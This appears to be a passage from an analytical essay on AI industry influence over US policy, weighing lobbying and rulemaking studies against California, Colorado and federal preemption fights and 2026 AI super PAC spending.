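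One of their examples is President Biden's rules for AI developers. These included disclosure requirements under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defense. Republicans and the industry considered the requirements an overreach, and Trump repealed Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025. Trump had not used the act on AI companies by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), but the companies were under heavy pressure to cooperate with measures the White House called voluntary. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term "presidential regulation" to the 2026 curbs on Anthropic's AI models, although the curbs aren't a pure case of it because the Commerce Department imposed them.

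Meyer and Sitaraman explain where legal power lies, not who influences the president. If the president acts on personal priorities, companies may have to please the government more than the government has to please them. But a president who can act alone is also convenient to lobby. A company executive who can reach the president doesn't need to win over a committee, an agency and a court, whereas a union or safety group may not know that a decision is coming. Presidential regulation could therefore strengthen a closed network or break one up, depending on whether the same companies keep getting what they ask for.

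Decisions made this way should also be less stable, since the next president can reverse them and the current one can change course after a brief political setback. Companies might then ask Congress for a binding law only because they want stable rules, and observers could easily mistake their support for regulation for an attempt to keep out competitors.

### What each account predicts

The presidential account in the table applies Meyer and Sitaraman's argument about legal power to influence. A single decision will rarely show which of the four accounts holds, but they predict different patterns over several years.

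| | Closed-network | Competing-groups | Conditional | Presidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has access?** | A few large companies, agency officials and committee members | Many organized groups, through several institutions | A few companies on quiet issues, many groups on noisy ones | People the president trusts, fears or needs |
| **Do companies split?** | Rarely on the main policy, though they may divide the gains | Often, and on important questions | When a rule affects them differently or publicity isolates them | Yes, as each seeks its own deal |
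| **How stable is policy?** | Stable for decades | Frequent adjustments as losers organize | Stable until an event or scandal makes the issue salient | Unstable, with sudden reversals |
| **What does publicity do?** | Brings brief concessions that later fade | Attracts new groups and gives losers another chance | Reduces the advantage companies have by default | Matters if it changes the president's priorities |
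| **What would count against it?** | The agency keeps enforcing costly rules that leading companies oppose, long after attention fades | The same few companies keep winning against well-funded opponents | Companies do as well on noisy issues as on similar quiet ones | Congress or an agency repeatedly makes lasting AI rules that the president opposes |

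## What studies of other policy fields show about who wins

AI policy is too new to have a long record of decisions, so the best tests of these predictions come from other fields. Political scientists have recorded who wanted what, and who got it, across thousands of bills and rules. They counted different things, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Some conclude that organized business has a large effect on American policy, and others that money explains almost nothing about who wins.

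### Public opinion and interest groups

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 poll questions from between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in federal policy. From the answers they estimated the views of someone with a middle income and of someone richer than 90% of Americans. Then they checked whether the government made each change within four years.

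For interest groups, they took the organizations that *Fortune* magazine had listed as the most powerful in Washington and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They scored each proposal by how these groups lined up:

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favor plus half the number somewhat in favor, and O counts opponents in the same way. The logarithms (ln) reflect an assumption that an eleventh ally adds less than a second. A proposal with no opponents scores 0.69 with one supporter and 1.79 with five, while a proposal with ten groups on each side scores zero.

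Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the middle-income effect almost vanished. If the affluent and interest groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of becoming policy whether few or most middle-income people liked it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five. The chance was 16% when five powerful groups strongly opposed a proposal and none supported it, and 47% when the groups were strongly in favor.

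Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually agree. The study's own data support this, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two groups' opinions (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Average citizens therefore often get the policies they want, which Gilens and Page never denied. They called this "democracy by coincidence", because the majority gets its way when the affluent or organized groups happen to want the same thing.

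The agreement between the two groups also makes their separate effects harder to estimate. With a correlation of 0.78, either group's opinions account for about 61% of the variation in the other's. The finding that average citizens have no effect therefore depends heavily on the questions where the two groups disagreed. These included trade, taxes and corporate regulation, so average citizens' losses on them mattered. Gilens and Page have good evidence that ordinary opinion rarely changes policy by itself, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

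The affluent person in Gilens and Page's study was not very rich, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. In a separate survey from 2011, the richest 2% agreed much more closely with the richest 10% than with the average respondent. Gilens and Page therefore think they understated the influence of the truly wealthy.

They also separated business groups from groups with a mass membership, such as unions and gun owners. The combined effect of the business groups was nearly twice as large, mostly because about twice as many of them took part in a typical issue. The average business group had about as much effect as the average mass-membership group.

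Interest groups as a whole did not represent the public. Their positions had almost no correlation with average opinion (0.04), and those of business groups had a slightly negative one (−0.10). This counts against Truman's idea that officials protect unorganized people because they fear those people might organize.

The polls covered subjects on which the public could plausibly have an opinion, so narrow favors to one or two companies hardly appear. Such a sample could easily include a question about whether to test AI models before release, but probably not one about how much computing power should trigger the test, which developers may care about more. Together, the three sets of preferences also explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

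### Ninety-eight lobbying campaigns

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, chose issues by asking lobbyists instead of using polls. They drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, with the most active ones more likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each for the last federal issue that had come up in their work. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, even if those people didn't work together.

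Policy had not changed on most of the issues, 68 of them after two years and 58 after four. When the government did change policy, it tended to make significant changes (27 issues) rather than modest ones (13).

The side with more money won about half the time. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the 64 issues where the researchers could make the comparison, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47%. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

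One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the activist group ACT UP, which had no lobbyists, faced the main association of drug companies, one of the most powerful lobbies in Washington. But ACT UP had many allies and the drug companies had few, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than the two organizations. President Clinton also supported the activists, and he put the measure into effect by executive order after Congress dropped it.

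Well-resourced sides tended to face well-resourced opponents, with correlations of about 0.4, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. In seven of these, the richer side defended existing policy, and it succeeded in six. In the other twelve, the richer side wanted a change, and policy changed in five, about the same rate as in the whole sample. Money may be more useful for stopping changes than for producing them, although 19 cases are too few to be sure.

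Money mattered more when the researchers measured each side's advantage in resources over its opponents. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of this advantage raised a defender's estimated chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%, and a challenger's from 17% to 32%. The effect was weaker over four years. Baumgartner and colleagues call it modest, but a company with a billion dollars at stake would still find it worth paying to almost double its chances.

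The sample represents lobbying of Congress better than lobbying of agencies. The researchers interviewed lobbyists who worked directly for an organization, and these lobbyists often leave lawsuits and small technical rules to lawyers and engineers. A lobbyist seeking a favor that depended on secrecy could also have named a different issue when interviewed. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, highlights another of the book's points, that groups with money get to compete even when they don't win. The problems of the poor were absent from Congress's agenda.

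### Comments on agency rules

Lobbying leaves a better record in rulemaking than in Congress, because notice and comment puts both the requests and the agency's answers in writing.

In an early study of these records, "Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process" (1998), Marissa Golden examined comments on eleven rules from three federal agencies. Businesses dominated the comments at two of the agencies, but Golden found no undue business influence on the outcomes. Agencies mostly listened to commenters who already supported their plans. Eleven rules are a small sample from which to generalize.

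*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. Studies of this kind have to reduce each comment to something countable, often whether its author wants more or less regulation. Such a measure would be misleading in Stigler's favorite case, where a company asks for a strict rule because its rivals can't meet it.

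*Comments That Count* (2026) reports similar results for letters from public companies about corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Most of the letters defended management, and many came from companies with signs of weak governance. The commission was more likely to cite the companies' letters in its final rules and to make material changes in the direction they wanted. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) lists studies that found that comments changed rules at the Federal Reserve, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and several other bodies.

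Alexander Love, a more skeptical researcher, examined whether agencies changed their rules when they replied to comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on AI proposals, summarizes his analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping the policy they wanted.

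Only about a third of the citations came with a change to the text, which is a good reason to distrust any study that treats a citation as a sign of influence. But an unchanged text can also be a victory, since a company that likes the draft wants the agency to leave it alone. And some of the changes that were made may have greatly benefited someone.

Commenters' success also depends on the type of change they request. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro studied rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, if an AI agency clarified that an updated model is not a "new" one, a developer could avoid testing its next release.

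Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that researchers measure the wrong thing when they compare whole documents, as they usually do, because companies are affected by each separate instruction about what they must, must not or may do. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) matched 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings to the particular obligations they addressed. Tran and colleagues cite it among the computational studies that found, at best, weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain. If only a third of proposed obligations survive, agencies rewrite their drafts heavily, but much of the rewriting doesn't seem to follow the comments.

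#### Mass campaigns

Critics of industry usually have many supporters but few technical staff, so they often ask their supporters to send comments to regulators. In one large dataset of public comments on federal rules, 100 organizations generated more than 80% of the comments. Most of these organizations belonged to the same public-interest coalitions.

Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules between 2012 and 2017 in *Lost in the Flood*. The agency replied to the vast majority of the campaigns, though it cited them less often than other comments. The final rules generally did not match what the campaigns wanted.

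Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research that suggests why. Mass comments tend to contain little new information, and an agency can't do much with thousands of copies of the same letter. Organized interests, by contrast, send enormous submissions that seem designed to put evidence on the record for a later lawsuit. Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

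Mass campaigns may still have indirect effects. Judge-Lord's *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from a longer work on these campaigns, suggests that they probably work by drawing in members of Congress. Agencies were also more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice to a rule when many people commented, though adding a discussion is much easier than changing a requirement.

### Influence outside the comment period

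By the time an agency asks for comments, it has usually settled most of the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Public Participation in Rulemaking at Federal Agencies* (2020) objects that agencies choose whom to listen to while drafting, so interest groups can have great influence before the public knows a rule is coming.

Industry had far more contact than public-interest groups with the EPA before the agency proposed its limits on toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. Industry averaged 84 informal communications with the agency per rule, and public-interest groups averaged 0.7. During the comment period, industry supplied about 81% of the comments and public-interest groups 4%, which is still a large gap but a much smaller one. The 84 contacts don't prove influence, since the agency needed technical facts that only the plants' owners had. But if a company gets what it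 wants in the proposal, it has nothing left to ask for in its comments, and a researcher who compares the proposal with the final rule will record no influence.

White House review gives groups another chance to influence a regulation. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that rules were more likely to change when groups lobbied. A change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. A change is not always the one the lobbyists requested, and business groups may choose to lobby on rules the White House already dislikes. Even so, the imbalance is evidence against the idea that all groups that lose at the agency can recover equally well elsewhere.

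Some influence is hidden even from officials. "Hall of Mirrors" (2021), by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, matched corporate foundations' grants to non-profits with comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. A non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company's foundation gave it money. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comments.

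A company may fund groups that already agree with it, as many of Walker's patrons probably did, though the timing of the grants makes pure coincidence less likely. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the agency changed its mind. An official will take an argument more seriously if it comes from both a company and a charity than if the company makes it twice. If an AI developer's foundation paid for a civil society group's work, an AI agency could easily mistake the group's support for independent agreement, and so could a researcher counting the groups on each side.

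### Why the results seem to conflict

Findings on rulemaking look most alike on who has access and differ most on who changed the text of the rules. Findings on legislation are harder to reconcile. Gilens and Page found that interest groups matter a great deal, while Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources hardly matter.

Both teams used the *Fortune* list of powerful organizations. In the 98 issues, a side with more of these organizations was no more likely to win. But on 17 of the issues, listed organizations were on opposing sides. Gilens and Page subtracted the groups against a proposal from the groups for it, so their data kept only the imbalance between the two sides, and such conflicts mostly disappeared.

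To see how much difference this makes, suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing when both sides spend the same amount, and each extra million dollars one side spends moves that chance by five percentage points.

| Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | 30% |
| $6 million | $6 million | 30% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 30% |
| $6 million | Nothing | 60% |
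| Nothing | $4 million | 10% |

Spending rises fivefold across the top three rows, but the bill's chance of passing stays at 30% because the two sides offset each other. If the opponents in the third row stopped spending, the chance would jump to 80%, so each side has to spend as long as the other does. A researcher who had only those three rows might wrongly conclude that lobbying is a waste of money.

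Subtraction doesn't fully solve the problem, because groups choose which bills to lobby on. Suppose that without lobbying, a popular bill would have a 70% chance of passing and an unpopular one a 10% chance. Opponents ignore the unpopular bill and outspend the popular bill's supporters by $4 million, which cuts its chance to 50%. The popular bill is still five times as likely to pass as the unpopular one, so a careless researcher could conclude that lobbying against a bill helps it.

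The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers another way to reconcile the findings. It argues that the total resources on each side cancel out, while a small top tier of established groups still gets what it wants. This explanation would fit the closed-network model, but it fits poorly with the result for the *Fortune* list. If a top tier reliably got its way, having more of its members on a side should have helped that side at least somewhat. The two studies also differ less than their conclusions suggest, since both leave more than 90% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

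A group's wins also don't prove that it caused the outcomes. A lobbyist who supports only bills that are certain to pass will have a perfect record and no influence. Gilens and Page explain that Mark Smith, who studied the US Chamber of Commerce, didn't treat its success rate as proof of influence, because a group may choose which issues to take a stand on partly by guessing who will win.

Influence can also fail to show up in the result. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally in government who voted against a bill, as the lobbyist had asked, but didn't press anyone else to. The ally was seeking donations from the high-tech industry and would not lead a fight against it. Judged by his vote alone, he would look like a loyal opponent of the bill.

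Proposals that nobody makes are even harder to count. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy reflects decades of lobbying, so a study of attempts to change it misses whatever powerful groups won before the study began. A study of airline lobbying in 1960, when the Civil Aeronautics Board already protected the established carriers, could have found little lobbying and no obvious victories. Gilens and Page reduce the problem by starting with polls, which include some ideas that Congress never seriously considered. But they can't tell whether officials rejected an idea or refused to look at it, and they miss ideas that pollsters didn't think to ask about.

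### How the accounts fare

The best evidence for the closed-network model comes from studies of agencies. Business had far more contact with the EPA before it proposed rules than other groups did, more influence through comments in Yackee and Yackee's sample, and more apparent success at White House review. This advantage could support a closed network, but none of these studies shows a stable triangle of the same firms, officials and legislators, because they mostly count categories such as "business" instead of tracking the same people over time.

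Congress looks more like the competing-groups model. Opponents usually had similar resources, and about 40% of the active participants in the 98 issues were government officials who had taken a side, which roughly fits Sabatier's idea of advocacy coalitions. Business won nine of its eleven fights with unions, but only nine of sixteen against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. This suggests that a coalition of safety groups and unions critical of AI could do better than the unions alone. The numbers are small, however, and the correlation between interest groups' positions and public opinion is low, so even a fair contest among groups may leave most people unrepresented.

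The two legislative studies disagree about how often businesses oppose each other. Gilens and Page rarely found business groups on both sides of a proposal, while Baumgartner and colleagues found them on opposing sides of most issues. The samples probably explain much of this difference. Polls cover broad questions such as taxes, on which companies tend to agree, whereas lobbyists work mostly on narrower questions that often set one industry against another. The AI industry could therefore look united over preemption and still be divided over the details of a test.

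Some results support the conditional model directly. Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments. It found that groups had less influence on a rule when Congress was paying attention to it, but that the president's attention did not have this effect. This is close to Culpepper's argument that business does best when the public isn't paying attention, although legislators' attention is not the same as the public's.

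In the 98 issues, by contrast, publicity had almost no correlation with whether policy changed. This is a weak test of Culpepper's prediction that companies will win less often on publicized issues, because a company can lose whether or not policy changes. If publicity made companies lose both when defending existing laws and when attacking them, the effects on policy change could cancel out.

The president's influence fits neither of the main accounts very well. When the administration wanted a change, the estimated chance that existing policy would last two years fell from 88% to 29%. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the twelve issues where the administration pushed for it, but on only one of the eighteen where the administration defended existing policy. Baumgartner and colleagues found no comparable effect for members of Congress. Some of this is probably selection,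 since presidents may avoid fights they expect to lose. The data also predate the recent growth of presidential regulation that Meyer and Sitaraman describe, which would probably make the president matter more.

The influence of affluent opinion is also hard to reconcile with either model, since both explain little about rich people who don't belong to an organized group. Love's finding about citations fits both models poorly too. An agency that answers the best-funded commenters in detail but keeps its original text hasn't been captured by them, and it isn't following the balance of pressure as Becker's theory predicts it would.

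Inertia also affects who wins. Even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. When both the affluent and interest groups strongly supported a change, the figure was about 56%. Congress has two chambers and very little time for any one subject, and the president can veto its bills, so neither a closed network nor competition among groups is needed to explain why most proposals fail. For now, inertia helps the AI companies that want no federal regulator, because they only have to prevent a bill from passing. If Congress did create a regulator, inertia would protect it, along with any loophole a company had gotten into its statute.

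## Whether the AI industry acts as one and gets its way in laws and elections

Legislative inertia makes it easier for AI companies to stop a law than to pass one, and between 2024 and 2026 they tried to do both. Most of the large developers opposed a safety bill in California, and business groups fought a discrimination law in Colorado. Developers and investors, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also asked Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

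| Measure | Main supporters | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety groups, the actors' union, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Safety groups, Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, business associations | Became law |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Consumer and civil rights groups, unions | Technology companies, start-ups, local employers | Became law, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it |
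| Federal preemption (2025–2026) | The White House, House Republican leaders, most large developers and their investors | State officials of both parties, child-safety groups, unions | Congress has not passed it |

### California tries twice

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage.

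Anthropic asked for amendments, and Wiener accepted several. One removed a proposed state office for frontier AI, and another limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before its AI model had done any harm. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to xAI.

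Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out AI models by cost and size and so could miss smaller ones used for dangerous purposes. The veto gave most of the industry what it wanted, but the closed-network model doesn't explain why majorities in both houses voted for the bill against some of the state's biggest companies. Its passage looks like Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, with Wiener as the campaigning politician. Culpepper's theory fits less well, because the companies won a highly publicized fight. It is also unclear how much their lobbying mattered, since Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills at around the same time and may simply have disliked this one.

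Wiener came back the next year with SB 53, as pluralists would expect of someone who had lost. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or a way to shut a model down. Its penalties are also much smaller, at most $1 million per violation. For a first harmful violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing to train the model, so a developer that spent $1 billion could have been fined $100 million.

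Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pointed out that leading developers already did much of what it required. The closed-network model predicts this kind of support. But the strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does little to keep out start-ups. Wiener's side got a law after its first bill failed, and the developers avoided most of the burdens that bill would have placed on them.

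Something similar happened in New York. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties in the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The changes brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors and executives, objected to the stronger version but supported the final one. Much of the industry had resisted California's law but could then defend it as a standard elsewhere.

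### Colorado replaces its law before using it

Colorado's act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, dealt with discrimination. Employers, banks and landlords that used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have had to assess the system's effects. They and the system's developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Polis had doubts about the act from the start and asked legislators to improve it before its planned start in February 2026.

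In a special session in August 2025, legislators tried to settle how developers and the businesses that used their systems would share liability. The deal collapsed when technology companies objected, and the legislature instead postponed the act until the end of June 2026. Before that date, it passed a narrower replacement without the general duty of care. The new law will mainly require businesses to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain unfavorable results and offer human review.

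Wilson expected this difference between creating a policy and amending it. By 2025 employers and software companies knew what the act would cost them, while most of the people whom an algorithm would wrongly reject did not know it would happen to them. The opponents were also politically stronger than a handful of frontier developers would have been, because every legislator's district has hospitals, schools and small businesses.

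Business won in Colorado, but that doesn't mean AI developers control the state's policy, because developers and their customers wanted opposite things on liability. The result isn't clear evidence of capture either, because Polis was not alone in thinking the original act needed work.

### Congress refuses to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Most of the big developers and their investors supported the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it far too blunt, because it would have stopped states from acting while setting no federal standard. Governors and attorneys general from both parties also opposed it.

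The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That margin makes the ban look more unpopular than it was, because even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year compromise and then abandoned it, partly because she feared it would weaken protections for children and musicians.

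Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn and met resistance from Trump's own side. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Michael Toscano, a conservative researcher, blaming the policy's unpopularity on David Sacks, whom he described as an adviser from Big Tech with interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Congress left preemption out of its annual defense bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order instead.

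In its executive order, the administration told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an order can't repeal them, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. It criticized Colorado's act in particular, so the threat may have contributed to the act's rewriting, although Colorado businesses had wanted changes since 2024.

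In March 2026 the White House published a framework that again asked Congress to override state laws and advised it not to create a new AI regulator. There was some chance of a deal. Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, signaled that she was open to the framework, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. In July Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". In October some Democrats still feared that Republicans would push a bill through in the last weeks of the old Congress, Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). Now that Democrats have won both houses, Congress is far less likely to override state laws, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Most Democratic proposals would set minimum federal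 rules and let states go further.

The failure of preemption is the strongest evidence against the closed-network model. For more than a year, the president, House leaders and most of the largest companies wanted preemption, but Congress didn't pass it. Developers were also closer to agreement on preemption than on safety testing. Even Anthropic objected mainly to preemption without a federal standard, since its own leaked draft bill would have displaced many state laws. The competing-groups model explains the result well, because the proposal threatened state officials in both parties who already had offices, staff and voters. The conditional model also explains it well, because an industry tends to be most united on broad issues that the public also notices.

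The president got further by acting alone, as Meyer and Sitaraman would expect, but he could only threaten the states.

### What lobbying money bought

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to its disclosures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent less than Meta but more than Nvidia, which spent about $5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, from taxes to children's safety, so they don't show how much it spent on AI lobbying. They also leave out lobbying in the states. Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz fought safety rules aggressively there, while Anthropic pushed for regulation.

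Spending more does not appear to have bought companies the laws they wanted. Meta's $26 million does not appear to have achieved more than Anthropic's $3 million, and Congress has not overridden the states, as it probably would have if spending decided the outcome. The companies that opposed a federal regulator did get what they wanted, which fits the study of 98 lobbying campaigns, where money seemed more useful for stopping changes than for producing them. But most bills fail anyway, so this isn't strong evidence that the money made a difference.

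### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025, a month after the Senate voted against the ban on state laws. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

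The cryptocurrency industry had provided a model for the AI industry. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. His defeat could discourage other politicians from opposing the industry. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future and support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's central nonprofit, on condition that none of it goes toward influencing elections, so the common description of Public First as Anthropic-backed is only partly right. The condition became public only when journalists asked about it, according to Transformer's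 *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Until then, many politicians and reporters had assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign ads, and Public First benefited from looking like a richer opponent than it was.

The money may still help the campaigns indirectly. People usually read the tax rules as requiring a nonprofit of this kind to keep election work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections within that limit. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic has a conventional PAC too, which collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee,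 as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports.

### Why safe seats produce a good record

According to NDTV Profit's early-November figures, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won. Public First had spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates had won. Two races involving Leading the Future were still uncalled. In one of them, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi has since lost to the Democrat Scott Colom, according to The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026). Leading the Future's final total is therefore 41 or 42 wins out of 48, or at least 85%, compared with 59% for Public First.

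The spending totals are also uncertain. An independent tracker cited by Sataua found that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined total. The networks presumably count other expenses, such as the at least $2 million that Leading the Future's side spent on the race for governor of Florida.

A network's win rate depends on which candidates it picks as well as on what its money does for them. Suppose one network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who have an even chance. On average, 42 of them would win even if the network's money had no effect. Suppose another network backs 17 candidates who start with even chances, and its money raises each one's chance to 60%. On average, about ten of them would win. The first network would have a much better record, even though only the second changed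 any results. But ten wins out of 17 wouldn't prove that the second network's money worked, because at even chances ten or more of the 17 would still win about 31% of the time.

Leading the Future mostly backed likely winners. Its first successes included Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans endorsed by Trump. Both won their primaries without a run-off, so the races were never close, as Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out. In the same round, three Texas candidates backed by Public First went to run-offs, and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her primary after Public First's network spent $1.6 million supporting her.

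Both networks became more cautious as the general election approached. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

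Money can matter in a safe seat because the primary often decides the winner. When Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in Georgia, Iowa and Montana, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* called their districts reliably Republican but noted that all three had primary challengers. Aaron Flint, the Montana candidate, lost in November, so his seat was less safe than it looked.

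Backing a sure winner can also gain a group an ally in Congress. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, told Scripps News that the spending would pay off once the new Congress took office (*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). It may, but some of the politicians the network backed look like unreliable allies. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida with the network's help, came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

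The ads are little evidence of what voters think about AI regulation. The network's first ad for Gober praised American technology investment and didn't mention AI directly, so voting for Gober hardly showed support for preemption.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The largest fight between the networks was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. In June Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four points.

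The opponents of regulation spent heavily and won, but their money may not have decided the race, because Lasher was the favorite from the start. Governor Hochul and the district's retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, supported him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* estimates that AI safety groups spent more than $19 million on Bores. Bloomberg and Leading the Future together spent at least $18 million on the other side, so the two sides spent roughly similar amounts.

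Bores's prospects improved after Leading the Future attacked him. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when the network entered the race in November 2025 and 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates faded. Polls showed Bores nine points behind in April and no more than four behind in May. The attack brought him national publicity and large donations, which may have helped him more than the ads hurt. But he might have won if Leading the Future had stayed out after the donations began to arrive. The result doesn't show which effect was larger.

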